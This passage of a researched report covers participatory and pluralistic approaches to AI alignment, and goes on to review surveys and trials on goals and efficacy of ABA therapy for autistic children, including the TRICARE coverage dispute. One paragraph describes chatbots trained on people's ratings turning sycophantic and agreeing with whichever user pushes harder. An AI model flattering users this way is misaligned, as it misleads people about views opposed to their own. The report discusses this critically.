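In 2025 OpenAI tried something similar with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. As OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a set of prompts. A model that ranked the same answers according to the Spec agreed with the participants about 80 percent of the time. Researchers and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals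 reflected what they meant.

Agreeing on principles also doesn't settle how to apply them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared two ways of using the same list of principles to choose between answers: having an AI judge weigh the principles together, and counting each principle as a separate vote, with the majority winning. The two methods chose the same answer only 73 percent of the time.

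Beltoft and colleagues propose recording disagreement in the document. Their citizens' body would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, meaning deliberately left open. A contested provision would have a main text and one or more minority texts of equal standing, with a record of who supported each and why. The disagreement must survive informed discussion, be shared by a group, not just held by individuals, and concern values rather than facts.

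The dispute over eye contact would only partly qualify. Whether looking at a teacher helps a particular child learn is a factual question, but how much discomfort the learning justifies is not. Recording both views would stop anyone from presenting the majority's answer as a consensus, and the minority could later use its text to reopen the question. Meanwhile, the model would still need instructions. Beltoft and colleagues suggest it could present both positions, default to the main text, or refer the matter to a person.

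In their simulations, the document stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as good-faith members held three-quarters of the seats on the deciding body. Researchers can set who holds the seats in a simulation, but on a real committee someone has to appoint the members. At the IACC, a single official chose the new public members.

### Three kinds of pluralistic model

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three behaviors people might want from an AI system when users disagree. An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable views. A steerable model answers faithfully from whichever perspective the user specifies. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in some population would.

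If a distributional model based on the 100 people above were asked many times whether to teach eye contact, it would answer yes 90 percent of the time and no 10 percent. That would help predict survey results but would be poor advice for a parent, who gets one answer and may not know that others exist. An Overton model would give the parent both views and the reasons for them, and a steerable one could explain how an autistic adult might see the question. None of these models determines which goal to adopt. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, accept that combining people's judgments into one can be useful when a system has to choose an action.

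Their survey of 70 works found much less research on some of these aims than on others. Only four of the works that met its stricter criteria tested Overton pluralism, and all four did so for a whole population. None tested whether a model covers the range of views within a smaller group, which an autistic user would need to know. Many studies examine whether models misrepresent people's values, but *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) finds few that try to match a model's answers to a real population's.

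A model can also predict a whole population's preferences accurately while being wrong about every group within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80 percent prefer option A and one in which 20 percent do. A model that swaps the two figures predicts the overall 50 percent perfectly but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

A model can also lose its pluralism during a conversation. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that training on people's ratings teaches chatbots to give in to pressure from users. A parent who pushes for eye-contact training might hear only agreement, and so might an autistic adult who argues against it. Both would think the AI was on their side, without learning why the other disagrees.

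### Objections to shared decisions

The most common complaint is that participation is often token, with organizers collecting comments, doing what they had already planned, and then citing the comments as support. Beltoft and colleagues reply that consultation without binding power can be legitimate if the organizers say that is what they are offering. Organizers should also publish what participants asked for and explain each refusal, so that outsiders can compare the requests with the result. OpenAI did part of this by releasing the rankings it collected and explaining in general terms why it set some changes aside.

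Participation also takes work, which organizers often don't pay for. Mona Sloane and colleagues argue in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that companies can extract useful labor from people and call it inclusion. An autistic adult who spends evenings explaining why a therapy hurt is doing skilled and possibly painful work. AASPIRE's guidelines call for fair pay, which helps. But earnings can reduce some US disability benefits, so organizers may need to let people choose how and when they are paid. Better pay also makes participants more dependent on the organization they are supposed to criticize.

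The people who take part are rarely typical of everyone affected. They usually have spare time and strong views, and can read and write well. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and someone like Jonah Lutz couldn't take part in any of these projects. A lottery with quotas can reduce the imbalance among people who can answer. For those who can't, the organizers need to consult people who know them well and records of what they seek out and avoid, and should say that this evidence is indirect. Leaving the decision to a few professionals wouldn't solve the problem, because they are even less representative.

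The most serious objection is that participants may get to decide only details. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) describes a project in which people labeling anti-autistic language simplified the labeling scheme in a design session. That gave them real influence over the measure, but the project's purpose was already set. The same dissertation reports that most studies of robots for autistic people didn't involve autistic people even in the design stage. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most basic rules.

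OpenAI's reason is that someone ranking a single answer can't see some dangers, such as a rule that would let people manipulate voters on a large scale. This justifies some limits, and a clinic can likewise refuse to put a child's physical safety to a vote. But organizers should announce the limits before they invite anyone, and invite whoever set them. An insurer, for example, should attend from the first meeting, because if it will pay a clinic only to reduce autistic traits, autistic adults and parents could spend months agreeing on a better goal that the clinic can't afford to adopt.

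## How far autistic adults, parents and professionals disagree about goals

In surveys since 2022, autistic adults, parents and professionals largely agree on which goals matter most and least for autistic children, but they are still divided over whether therapists should work on autistic traits at all. This partly supports the view that the groups may disagree less with each other than with an older kind of therapy that clinics still provide and insurers still pay for. The extent of their disagreement matters because, if they want very different things, any shared procedure will badly disappoint at least one group.

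### What the groups agree on

*Priorities and Perspectives Regarding Goals and Outcomes of Support for Autistic Children* (Jordan, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of goals for children up to age 12. Communication was a high priority in seven of them, usually in whatever form suits the child, including sign language or a speech device. The child's mental health and well-being ranked high about as often, and autonomy, such as making choices and having some control over daily life, ranked high in six. The goals that ranked low were reducing autistic traits (four studies), play and typical social skills (three) and schoolwork (one).

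The count of four studies out of 15 may understate opposition to reducing autistic traits, because any study that didn't cover traits couldn't have ranked them low. The counts also give interviews with eight parents the same weight as a survey of 326 people.

Jordan and colleagues also found that studies from before 2020 tended to focus on skills training, behavior management and progress at school, while later ones focused on autonomy, well-being and changes to the child's surroundings. This would fit a general move away from older practice, but part of the change may come from asking different people, since the earlier studies mostly included parents and nearly all the studies that included autistic adults came later.

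A comparison within one survey avoids that problem. *Community perspectives on the appropriateness and importance of support goals* (Waddington, Minnell and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 87 autistic adults, 159 parents and 80 professionals in New Zealand and Australia. Participants imagined a three-year-old autistic child who could do something but mostly didn't, and rated each goal from 1 (high priority) to 4 (not a priority, or not appropriate). For each area, the table gives the percentage who called at least one goal inappropriate. In the first three areas, no more than 4 percent of all participants did.

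| Area | Autistic adults | Parents | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping adults support the child | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Quality of life | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| Reducing harmful behavior | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.27 |
| Communication | 2.03 (14%) | 1.83 (7%) | 1.87 (8%) |
| Taking part in activities | 2.57 (22%) | 2.20 (9%) | 1.82 (4%) |
| Play skills | 3.02 (47%) | 2.54 (22%) | 2.49 (14%) |
| Autism characteristics | 3.22 (72%) | 2.56 (35%) | 2.42 (36%) |

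Autistic adults, parents and professionals all ranked the same areas highest and put autism characteristics at or near the bottom. But someone who ranks eye contact last may think it should be taught after everything else or not taught at all. Autistic adults were twice as likely as the other two groups to object to at least one goal related to autism characteristics. The difference between a low priority and an objection matters more when a child has many hours of therapy, because a therapist with 40 hours a week has time to work on the lowest-ranked goals.

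### What autistic adults accept and reject

*The Social Validity of Behavioral Interventions* surveyed 235 autistic adults, most of them in the United States, on whether common aims of behavioral therapy were good goals. It reports the level of support for each goal, counting even slight agreement as support.

| Cluster | Goals, with the share of autistic adults in favor |
|---|---|
| Uncontroversial | Reducing danger 96.2%, improving quality of life 91.3%, reducing self-injury 90.9%, increasing independence 88.3%, toileting 87.9% |
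| Social | Communication 91.5%, interpersonal skills 80.3%, rules of interaction 68.8%, conversation 63.6%, school readiness 49.1% |
| Controversial | Reducing inattention or hyperactivity 49.1%, improving sensory tolerance 36.7%, reducing picky eating 32.2%, reducing noncompliance 26.8%, increasing eye contact 20.1%, reducing vocal stimming 19.0%, reducing motor stimming 11.9%, reducing fixations 9.0% |

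The researchers used a statistical method to group goals that people tended to rate alike, then named the clusters. No goal in the "Controversial" cluster had majority support. More than half the participants strongly disagreed with the goals of increasing eye contact and reducing stimming and fixations. But one in five thought increasing eye contact was a good goal, and the researchers would let a therapist work on such goals if the client wants to or if it would significantly improve the client's life.

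Chazin and colleagues found similar opposition when they surveyed 226 autistic adults, according to a summary by Mathur and colleagues. The overwhelming majority said therapists should never teach eye contact or reduce repetitive behavior, or should give these goals very low priority. They strongly approved of teaching children to communicate and stand up for themselves, for example by saying "stop" or "no."

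The 235 adults also rated methods. Only 35.1 percent accepted rewards such as candy or stickers, but 61.5 percent accepted rewards that follow naturally from the skill, such as letting a child play with a ball after he says "ball." The Autistic Self Advocacy Network's rule against using toys as rewards seems to exclude the ball too, which would make the network stricter on this point than most of the autistic adults surveyed. Most participants were willing to give parents (61.9 percent) and trained professionals (65.4 percent) a leading role in choosing goals. Far more wanted a leading role for autistic children who can communicate their needs (95.2 percent), and 96.1 percent wanted therapists to consult autistic adults.

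Almost everyone (99.1 percent) wanted therapists to promote any form of communication that works, while 13.1 percent wanted them to focus mainly on speech. Linden, Norbury and colleagues (2026), in *Language interventions for autistic people*, see a paradox here, because speech helps people achieve goals that nearly all the participants accepted, such as safety and independence. But a person can want a child to learn to talk and still object to a program that neglects other ways of communicating. Many autistic people do seem to value language highly. One autistic parent remarked that autistic people don't live on "autism island," and in Linden and colleagues' own survey of 356 people in the UK, autistic participants rated the importance of language at 8.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.0 among non-autistic participants.

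### Where the groups still differ

Hersh, Dwyer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 504 people, 278 of them autistic, for *Community member views on autism intervention*, published in *Autism in Adulthood*. In a companion paper on the same sample, *Community views of neurodiversity, models of disability and autism intervention* (2024), 53 of the 162 parents or caregivers and 35 of the 122 professionals were themselves autistic. Contrasting autistic adults with parents and professionals therefore misdescribes many of the people involved.

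Participants generally opposed normalization goals, but non-autistic people supported them more than autistic people did. *Neuro-affirmative support for autism, the Double Empathy Problem and monotropism*, which summarizes the project's results, describes this difference as large. Non-autistic participants were also moderately more supportive of teaching everyday skills, while autistic participants were slightly more supportive of changing society and the child's surroundings. Both groups valued well-being. Autistic participants were much less likely to want parents and professionals to lead in setting goals, although most of the 235 adults in the other survey accepted such a role.

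Practitioners can object to normalization more often than autistic people do. Sulek, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Community Priorities for Outcomes Targeted During Professional Supports for Autistic Children*, asked 181 people in Australia and New Zealand whether it was appropriate to reduce children's focused interests, reduce their sensory seeking or avoidance, train their social skills, or make their play look more typical. About three-quarters of practitioners called each of these goals inappropriate, compared with 57 to 63 percent of autistic participants and 31 to 42 percent of parents. Practitioners objected significantly more than other participants and parents significantly less, but the differences between autistic and non-autistic participants were not statistically significant.

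Sulek and colleagues suggest that practitioners had changed their minds in the two years since Waddington's survey. The difference may instead reflect who took part, since most of Waddington's participants lived in New Zealand, most of Sulek's lived in Australia, and neither sample was random. Two other studies show signs of change among professionals. In nine focus groups for *Redefining autism in adulthood interventions in and through social virtual environments*, Italian clinicians who support young autistic adults rejected the aim of making them behave typically. *Exploring the Social Validity and Diffusion Potential* describes a survey in which autistic adults, parents and early childhood special educators did not support goals that promote masking.

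These professionals may not be typical of ABA providers, since Sulek's practitioners worked in fields such as speech pathology, occupational therapy and psychology. *An Investigation into the Efficacy of Self-Monitoring* still describes repetitive behavior as a frequent target of treatment, although its researchers would leave harmless repetitive behavior alone. Waddington and colleagues add that many large clinical studies still measure reductions in autistic traits, often as their main outcome. So some of the conflict is with older practices that continue despite having lost much of their support.

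Parents are harder to describe as a group. Sulek and colleagues think parents may be more open to changing autistic traits because they deal daily with the difficulty of helping a child learn and take part, and because they see early childhood as a critical period. Parents' circumstances vary widely. In one study that Jordan and colleagues reviewed, Latino caregivers prioritized spoken language and structured support, and complained of a lack of bilingual resources.

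Lutz objects that self-advocates can't represent people like Jonah, which raises the question of whether people who know someone like him want different goals. Hersh and colleagues designed their survey partly to test this, by comparing participants who were close to autistic people who were nonspeaking or had intellectual disabilities with participants who were not. In Waddington's survey, parents whose children had global developmental delay (falling well behind in several areas) gave higher priority to daily living and play skills than other parents did, but not significantly higher priority to changing autism characteristics. This suggests that greater need leads parents to give practical skills more priority, but doesn't necessarily make them want their child to look typical.

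### Who answered, and what they were asked

Most of these surveys recruited volunteers through online advertisements. Women made up 83 percent of the participants in both Waddington's and Sulek's surveys, and 82 percent of the 235 autistic adults were White. Linden and colleagues report that about a quarter of autistic people speak few or no words, but only two of their 216 autistic participants used no spoken language. Few of the autistic adults in Waddington's survey had been diagnosed with intellectual disability.

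The autistic adults were also diagnosed late, at an average age of 25 to 28 in the three surveys that report it, so few of them can have had intensive therapy as preschoolers. Of the 235, 70 said they had received behavioral intervention as children. Those 70 didn't differ reliably from the others in their views on goals, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizable difference in either direction.

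Wording had a large effect as well. In Sulek's survey, 48.9 percent of participants called "social skills training" inappropriate, but only 9.2 percent objected to increasing a child's knowledge of ways to be social. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference between the goals, since a child can learn how other people behave without having to copy them. But asking about making play "appear more neurotypical" is close to a leading question, and parents might answer differently if asked about helping a child join a game.

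People who agree on a broad goal may also disagree about a particular child. Nearly everyone wants to reduce harmful behavior, but people differ on which behavior is harmful. Some Canadian parents in Caven and colleagues' survey listed refusing tasks alongside self-injury and running away as behavior that ABA could reduce. Only about a quarter of the 235 autistic adults supported reducing noncompliance, and some behavior analysts now treat a refusal as withdrawn assent. A parent and an autistic adult could therefore both support reducing harmful behavior but disagree about whether therapy should stop a boy from pushing his worksheet away.

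"Independence" is also ambiguous. Jordan and colleagues found that some researchers use it to mean doing things without help, while others mean making one's own choices, with help if necessary. A therapist using the first meaning might spend months teaching a girl to tie her shoelaces, while under the second the girl might choose shoes with Velcro and spend the time on something else. The surveys don't show how people would make such choices, because participants could call every goal a high priority, while a family has limited hours. The imaginary child in Waddington's study could already do whatever the goal required, so participants didn't have to weigh the goal against a long struggle to learn it.

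Considering a particular child could also sometimes reduce disagreement. A father who favors eye contact in general might drop the goal once he learns that eye contact hurts his daughter.

Much of this evidence comes from a small number of researchers. Only five of the 15 studies in the review asked autistic adults, parents and professionals. Hannah Waddington, who co-wrote the review, co-wrote three of those five. Patrick Dwyer co-wrote a fourth, and the fifth had ten participants. Dwyer also worked on the surveys of 235 and 504 people and on a collection of autistic adults' written comments on therapy goals by Schuck, Geng and colleagues. Several of these researchers are autistic or have autistic relatives. Jordan and colleagues rated the studies by how well they fit neurodiversity-affirming principles.

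Such commitments may influence which goals a survey lists and how it describes them. But they don't account for the main result, because Chazin's survey, which Mathur and colleagues present as part of behavior analysts' own research, found the same opposition to teaching eye contact. A similar survey of American behavior analysts and the parents they work with would help show whether the agreement extends to them.

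### Accepted, disputed and rejected goals

Neither Waddington nor Sulek reports a goal that most parents called inappropriate, so "rejected" in the table means that a large majority of autistic adults oppose a goal and that it ranks near the bottom for parents and professionals too.

| Standing | Goal | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Safety and less self-injury | Whether refusing a task counts as harmful |
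| Accepted | Well-being and quality of life | Little, when the goal is stated this broadly |
| Accepted | Communication | How much to concentrate on speech |
| Accepted | Toileting and other daily skills | Whether independence means managing without help |
| Accepted | Teaching adults to support the child | Little |
| Disputed | Social skills | Whether to offer typical behavior as information or train children to copy it |
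| Disputed | Play skills | Whether there is a right way to play |
| Disputed | Taking part in activities | Whether joining in requires the child to conform |
| Disputed | Tolerating sounds and other sensations | Whether to change the child or the surroundings |
| Rejected | More eye contact | One in five autistic adults favor it |
| Rejected | Less stimming | Some parents and professionals still consider it appropriate |
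| Rejected | Fewer or weaker special interests | Most practitioners in Sulek's survey call this inappropriate, but most parents don't |

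## Whether the therapy works, and by which measure

Parents, professionals and autistic adults mostly agree that children should learn to communicate and look after themselves. Several teams have pooled the results of many trials to find out whether ABA teaches these skills. Their answers differ because they counted different outcomes, accepted different kinds of trial, and classed different therapies as ABA.

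Most trials of early therapy measure IQ and adaptive behavior. Adaptive behavior means the communication, social and self-care skills a child uses in daily life. Trials usually measure it with the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales, for which a parent or other caregiver reports what the child does. The score compares the child with others of the same age, and the average is 100. Autistic children in these trials typically start at about 60 in both IQ and adaptive behavior.

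### What the trials found

For *Intensive behavioural interventions based on applied behaviour analysis for young children* (2021), Rodgers, Simmonds and colleagues obtained the original records of 491 children from 10 studies instead of relying on published averages. In each study, one group was due to receive at least 15 hours a week of ABA-based therapy, and another had the usual local services or a mixture of approaches. After one year, the ABA groups were ahead by nine IQ points, but there was no clear difference on the Vineland. After two years, they were ahead by 14 IQ points and seven Vineland points.

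None of the 10 research teams assigned children at random, and neither did Lovaas in 1987. The parents' preference or the family's location often decided who got ABA. In nine of the studies, the people assessing the children knew which therapy each child had received. Rodgers and colleagues conclude that bias could account for some or all of the apparent benefit.

The result for language also depended on the test, with studies that used one common test generally finding a benefit and those that used another finding none. Only three studies supplied data on the severity of autism itself, and they showed no clear difference. There was also no clear evidence that younger children gained more than older ones, the reason parents often give for not waiting. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule this out, and most of the children were under five.

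Because trials use different tests, reviewers often convert the results to a common scale, such as the standardized mean difference. This is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. Zero means the groups did equally well. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.31 means the average child who had the therapy did better than about 62 percent of the comparison group, rather than the 50 percent expected if the therapy made no difference.

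*Effectiveness and experiences of early intensive behavioral and naturalistic developmental behavior interventions* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 randomized trials with 893 participants. It estimates an effect of 0.31 on adaptive behavior, based on only five of those trials. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 0.04 to 0.59, so the benefit could be negligible or fairly large. Han and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low.

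On the Vineland, 0.31 is about three to five points, depending on how widely the children's scores vary. In *Concordance between patient-centered and adaptive behavior outcome measures after applied behavior analysis*, Choi, Lotfizadah and colleagues (2022) cite an estimate that the smallest change worth having is between 2 and 3.75 points. The average gain is therefore probably big enough to matter, but not by much.

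### What counts as ABA

Fifteen of Han's 16 trials tested naturalistic programs, in which therapists, parents or teachers work on a child's skills during play and everyday routines. The other trial tested more conventional ABA but measured only IQ, and too few trials measured IQ for Han and colleagues to calculate an average. They say their review confirms that ABA is effective, but none of their averages includes a conventional program. They acknowledge that specialists in naturalistic programs often consider these programs distinct from ABA, although the programs use its principles. A parent who reads that ABA works would still need to ask whether the local clinic offers what the trials tested.

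Project AIM, a review of therapies for children under eight that Sandbank and colleagues published in 2020 and updated in 2023, treats conventional behavioral therapy and naturalistic programs as separate categories. *Advances in supporting development in autistic children and youth* (Penner, Zwaigenbaum and colleagues, 2026) compares the two editions. In 2020, behavioral therapy had significant benefits when the reviewers counted every controlled study. When they counted only randomized trials, they had too few to estimate its effect on any outcome. This lack of trials doesn't show that behavioral therapy fails.

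By 2023 there were enough randomized trials to estimate two effects of behavioral therapy. The therapy improved children's emotional and challenging behavior, but its effect on social communication was too uncertain to tell whether it helped. Both estimates included caregivers' reports, and there weren't enough other data to leave those reports out.

| Review and trials | Outcome | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
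|---|---|---|---|
| Rodgers and colleagues: 10 non-randomized studies | IQ after two years | 14.1 points | 9.2 to 19.1 |
| | Adaptive behavior after two years | 7.0 points | 2.0 to 12.1 |
| Han and colleagues: randomized trials, nearly all naturalistic | Adaptive behavior | 0.31 | 0.04 to 0.59 |
| | Language | 0.42 | 0.24 to 0.60 |
| | Severity of autism | 0.73 | −0.06 to 1.51 |
| Project AIM 2023: randomized trials, behavioral | Emotional and challenging behavior | 0.58 | 0.11 to 1.06 |
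| | Social communication | 0.54 | −0.24 to 1.32 |
| Project AIM 2023: randomized trials, naturalistic | Adaptive behavior | 0.23 | 0.02 to 0.43 |
| | Autistic features | 0.38 | 0.17 to 0.59 |

The trials that Han and colleagues analyzed don't settle whether therapy reduces the severity of autism. The paper reports no effect, but the interval around its estimate runs from slightly below zero to a very large benefit. Project AIM found a modest reduction in autistic features across the 17 randomized trials of naturalistic programs that measured them.

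In the 2023 edition, the reviewers excluded reports by caregivers and teachers, then excluded outcomes at high risk of bias because the assessor could know who had received the therapy. Among all the types of therapy they reviewed, the only significant benefit left was that same reduction in autistic features among children in naturalistic programs. In Waddington's survey, autistic adults objected to goals of this kind more than to any others.

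This is partly because of how researchers measure outcomes. An examiner who doesn't know which children had the therapy can score autistic features in a single session, but can't see whether a boy dresses himself at home. His parents can, but they know he has had the therapy and may hope to see progress. Excluding parents' reports makes the evidence more trustworthy, but removes most of the evidence about everyday skills. A lower score for autistic features could mean, as Ne'eman warned, that a child communicates better or that he has learned to mask.

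The number of hours matters less than providers often suggest. Another Project AIM analysis, of 144 studies and 9,038 children, found no link between the intensity of a therapy and the size of its effect. Han and colleagues found a larger benefit for language in programs of 20 or more hours a week (0.72, against 0.34 for programs with fewer hours). But only two of the high-intensity trials they list measured language, and these match so closely in size, ages and proportion of boys that they may be the same trial counted twice.

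Penner and colleagues call it "outdated and reductive" to label a therapy simply as evidence based or not, but an insurer has to decide whether to pay for it.

### The US military's insurance dispute

TRICARE, the US military's health program, covers about 9.6 million service members, retirees and relatives. The Defense Health Agency, which runs it, has not accepted ABA as an ordinary medical benefit. Since July 2014 it has instead paid for the therapy through a temporary project, the Autism Care Demonstration, which now runs until the end of 2028. In the 2024 fiscal year, the project spent $518.9 million on 17,603 people, an average of $29,481 each, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on Autism Care Demonstration Program* (2026). (The Department of War is the Department of Defense under its new name.)

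In 2021 the agency tightened the project's rules. According to the National Academies, treatment goals had to address the core symptoms of autism, which the agency defines as deficits in social communication and restricted, repetitive behavior. The rules also barred technicians from working in schools and ruled out ABA in most community settings. An analyst could therefore propose to reduce hand-flapping, as a repetitive behavior, but had much less freedom to teach dressing or toileting. This reversed the priorities of most autistic adults surveyed, though the rules allowed work on communication, which those adults also support.

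Every child's provider had to administer the Vineland at set intervals, along with a scale of social impairment and an inventory of autism-related behavior, and parents had to complete questionnaires about their own stress. The Department of War says it can't determine from these data whether any therapy works, because it isn't conducting research. The results show how children in the project change over time, but not how they would have changed without ABA. Many records were also incomplete. Of 13,338 children who had joined in the previous three years, only 5,289 had been in the project long enough and had the two sets of inventory results needed for the latest analysis.

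The agency says ABA doesn't meet its standard for proven medical care. It says research hasn't established how many hours a child needs, which children benefit most, what results to expect, or which standard measures to use.

Congress asked the National Academies for an independent review, which came out in September 2025. The Academies commissioned an analysis of ABA programs that ran for more than 10 hours a week and at least six months. It covered 37 controlled trials, four of them randomized, and found repeated gains in IQ and adaptive behavior among children aged two to nine. The results for communication, language and daily living skills were positive but less robust. The committee concluded from this analysis and from reviews of narrower techniques, such as prompting, that there was "strong evidence of efficacy and effectiveness."

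That description is generous for 33 non-randomized trials and four randomized ones, given how much bias Rodgers and colleagues found in similar studies. But the committee also had to decide whether ABA met the military's legal definition of reliable evidence, which includes well-controlled studies, formal technology assessments, and the reports and positions of national medical and expert organizations. Many such organizations endorse ABA, so the therapy can meet the definition even if the trials leave real doubt about how much it helps.

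The agency's position has problems too. According to the National Academies, the agency covers speech, occupational and physical therapy for autistic children without demanding the same standard of evidence. The National Academies committee also objected to treating ABA like a vaccine with a correct dose, since the therapy includes many techniques and children's needs differ. Still, an insurer paying nearly $30,000 a year per child has good reason to ask how many hours help. Most children in the project received under five hours a week, below the 15 to 40 planned in the studies that Rodgers and colleagues analyzed, so those studies' results may not apply to them.

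The coverage rule also matched the evidence poorly. The agency limited ABA to core symptoms, for which Rodgers and colleagues found no clear benefit, and restricted work on everyday skills, where the evidence was better.

The National Academies advised the agency to end the demonstration, make ABA a regular benefit, and let analysts work on daily living skills and harmful behavior. They also wanted it to let providers choose suitable tests instead of requiring the same ones for every child. They also proposed an advisory council that would include military families, according to Air Force Times.

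When the report came out, the agency said in a statement to Military Times, carried by Air Force Times, that it was reviewing the recommendations and would continue the project in the meantime. The Department of War's report of April 2026 repeated, word for word, the agency's earlier statement that ABA did not meet the standard. On June 26, Schmitt and Gillibrand (2026), a Republican and a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary that more than nine months had passed without action on the recommendations. They argued that 12 years should be enough to determine whether a treatment works, but a project without a comparison group can't show this, however long it runs.

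That summer, the House Armed Services Committee included a provision in its version of the annual defense bill that would make the Pentagon report on its progress in carrying out the recommendations but would not change coverage. *Removing ‘Undue Burdens’ From Military Families Seeking Autism Care*, an appeal from the Military Officers Association of America, urged readers to support the provision.

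### When two measures of progress disagree

Providers who choose their own measures may track what matters to a particular child, but they also gain more control over how successful they appear. Choi and colleagues compared individual goals with a standardized measure, the Vineland, in 154 children aged 3 to 16 who had ABA for two years through a health system in Southern California. The behavior analyst and a parent set goals for each child in four areas: reducing unwanted behavior, basic communication, social use of language, and self-help. The analyst recorded which goals the child met, and parents completed the Vineland each year.

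If both approaches measured the same progress, children who met more of their goals should have gained more on the Vineland. The researchers tested this in all four areas after one year and again after two, and found no significant positive correlation. The highest of the eight correlations was 0.16, where 1 would mean that the measures rose together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. The only significant correlation was negative, at −0.19. Children who met more of their goals for reducing unwanted behavior in the second year tended to gain slightly less on the Vineland.

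Between the first and second years, the share of children meeting at least half their goals rose, while the share gaining at least two points on the Vineland fell. A clinic could therefore report improvement or decline, depending on which measure it used.

Choi and colleagues suggest several explanations. Analysts revised the goals every six months and may have learned to set easier ones. They also had a reason to overstate progress to show that the treatment worked, while parents had a reason to understate it to keep the service. The Vineland may also miss small gains because it compares children with others their age. A girl who learns to put on her coat can still lose points if her peers are learning faster.

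The researchers call the individual goals "patient-centered," but analysts and parents chose them, and the analysts recorded whether the children had met them. A child could meet every goal without caring about any of them. The study also left out children who stopped treatment within two years, some of whom may have stopped because they or their parents disliked it.

### Who runs the studies

Most studies of early intensive ABA came from groups involved in delivering it, according to Rodgers and colleagues. A researcher who runs an ABA clinic or trains its staff may earn less if a trial goes badly. In 2021 Kristen Bottema-Beutel and Shannon Crowley checked for such ties in 180 autism studies published over one year in eight behavior-analytic journals. In 84 percent, at least one author worked as an ABA provider or a consultant to providers, but only 2 percent disclosed this as a conflict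 of interest.

Such a tie doesn't make a result wrong, and people who deliver a therapy are often best placed to test it. But it makes safeguards more important, especially random assignment, assessors who don't know who had the therapy, and a plan published in advance that commits researchers to the outcomes they will measure. Rodgers and colleagues could not obtain such a plan for any of the 10 studies in their review. Their review has some protection against these conflicts because a separate research team collected and analyzed the records, although the original investigators supplied data and helped write it.

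### What the trials seldom ask

The studies that Rodgers and colleagues reviewed rarely recorded children's quality of life, mental health or well-being, and had almost no data on harm. Few followed children for more than two years. The one study with results after seven years found no significant advantage for ABA, though it hadn't found one earlier either.

The National Academies define a health outcome as physical and psychological well-being, including quality of life. By that definition, IQ and Vineland scores are proxy measures. They may be good ones for some purposes, but a trial that records only these scores can't show whether the child is happier.

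Preschoolers can't fill in a questionnaire about their quality of life, and a parent's answers are not the same as the child's, but researchers could ask many of the children when they are older. The Special Needs and Autism Project, a British study that Penner and colleagues describe, followed autistic children to the age of 23. Only 5 percent lived independently at that age, but the group's subjective quality of life was close to the national average, except in social relationships. Childhood IQ, autistic traits and adaptive behavior predicted education, employment, living situation and physical health, but not mental health, friendships or other aspects of quality of life.

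This study was not a trial of therapy, so it can't show what would happen if a program raised a child's IQ. But it gives researchers a reason to find the children from the ABA trials, many of whom are now adults, and ask how their lives are going.

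## What acting typical costs, and whether it is needed

People who took part in the early trials could also say whether the therapy hurt them, which researchers seldom tried to find out at the time. Medical researchers record adverse events, meaning anything bad that happens to a participant during a study, whether or not the treatment caused it. For example, a child might start having nightmares or crying before every session. In 2021, Kristen Bottema-Beutel and colleagues checked 150 reports on therapies for young autistic children and found that only 11 mentioned adverse events. *Maximizing the Quality and Reporting Standards of Autism Intervention Science* cites a later count of the 289 reports in Project AIM. About 10 percent mentioned adverse events, and only eight described how the researchers had watched for them.

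Trials of talking and training programs can record harm if researchers ask about it. In *Adverse event assessment in a parenting programme*, a trial unrelated to autism, 19 percent of families reported at least one adverse event during the program, but about 9 percent had already reported one for the four weeks before it started. After the first session, the figure was 10 percent for families in the program and 11 percent for families who attended a lecture instead. Without the lecture group, readers might have blamed the program for troubles that families have anyway. Most autism researchers have neither counted adverse events nor compared them with those in a similar group, so the lack of reported harm is not evidence that the therapies are safe.

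### Trauma surveys and hospital records

The best-known attempt to measure harm from ABA is Henny Kupferstein's 2018 survey of 243 autistic adults and 217 caregivers, *Evidence of increased PTSD symptoms in autistics exposed to applied behavior analysis*. Nearly half of the people who had received ABA had symptoms of post-traumatic stress, compared with 28 percent of those who had not.

Kupferstein was right to compare autistic people who had ABA with other autistic people, because autistic people report a lot of trauma whether or not they had ABA. In *Trauma and PTSD Symptoms*, 446 autistic adults aged 40 to 90 reported more trauma and more current symptoms than non-autistic people of the same age and gender. Almost none of these autistic adults could have had intensive ABA as small children.

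The survey has serious flaws, though. Kupferstein recruited partly through social media and autism support groups, where people with bad memories of therapy may have been keener to answer. At least half of the respondents came through a research registry, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. According to *Ins and Outs of Applied Behavior Analysis (ABA) Intervention*, a review of the therapy, Kupferstein accepted self-diagnosis without asking for records and wrote the 26 questions for this survey alone, so they aren't a clinical test. Justin Leaf and three colleagues published a rebuttal the same year, arguing that flaws in the survey's methods and concepts called for extreme caution. That seems right, because the survey shows that some people who had ABA now have serious symptoms, but not how common this is or whether the therapy caused it.

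Personal accounts explain better than surveys how therapy might cause trauma. *Affirming Neurodiversity within Applied Behavior Analysis* quotes the autistic writer Sparrow, whose childhood therapists kept going when Sparrow cried. Sparrow had "zero sense of personal power" and learned that only complying would make them stop. This is how a child experiences escape extinction. If it is the main source of the trauma, therapists could prevent much of the harm by respecting refusals, even if they kept teaching typical behavior. In that case, dropping eye contact from the treatment plan would not help a child whose refusals they still ignored.

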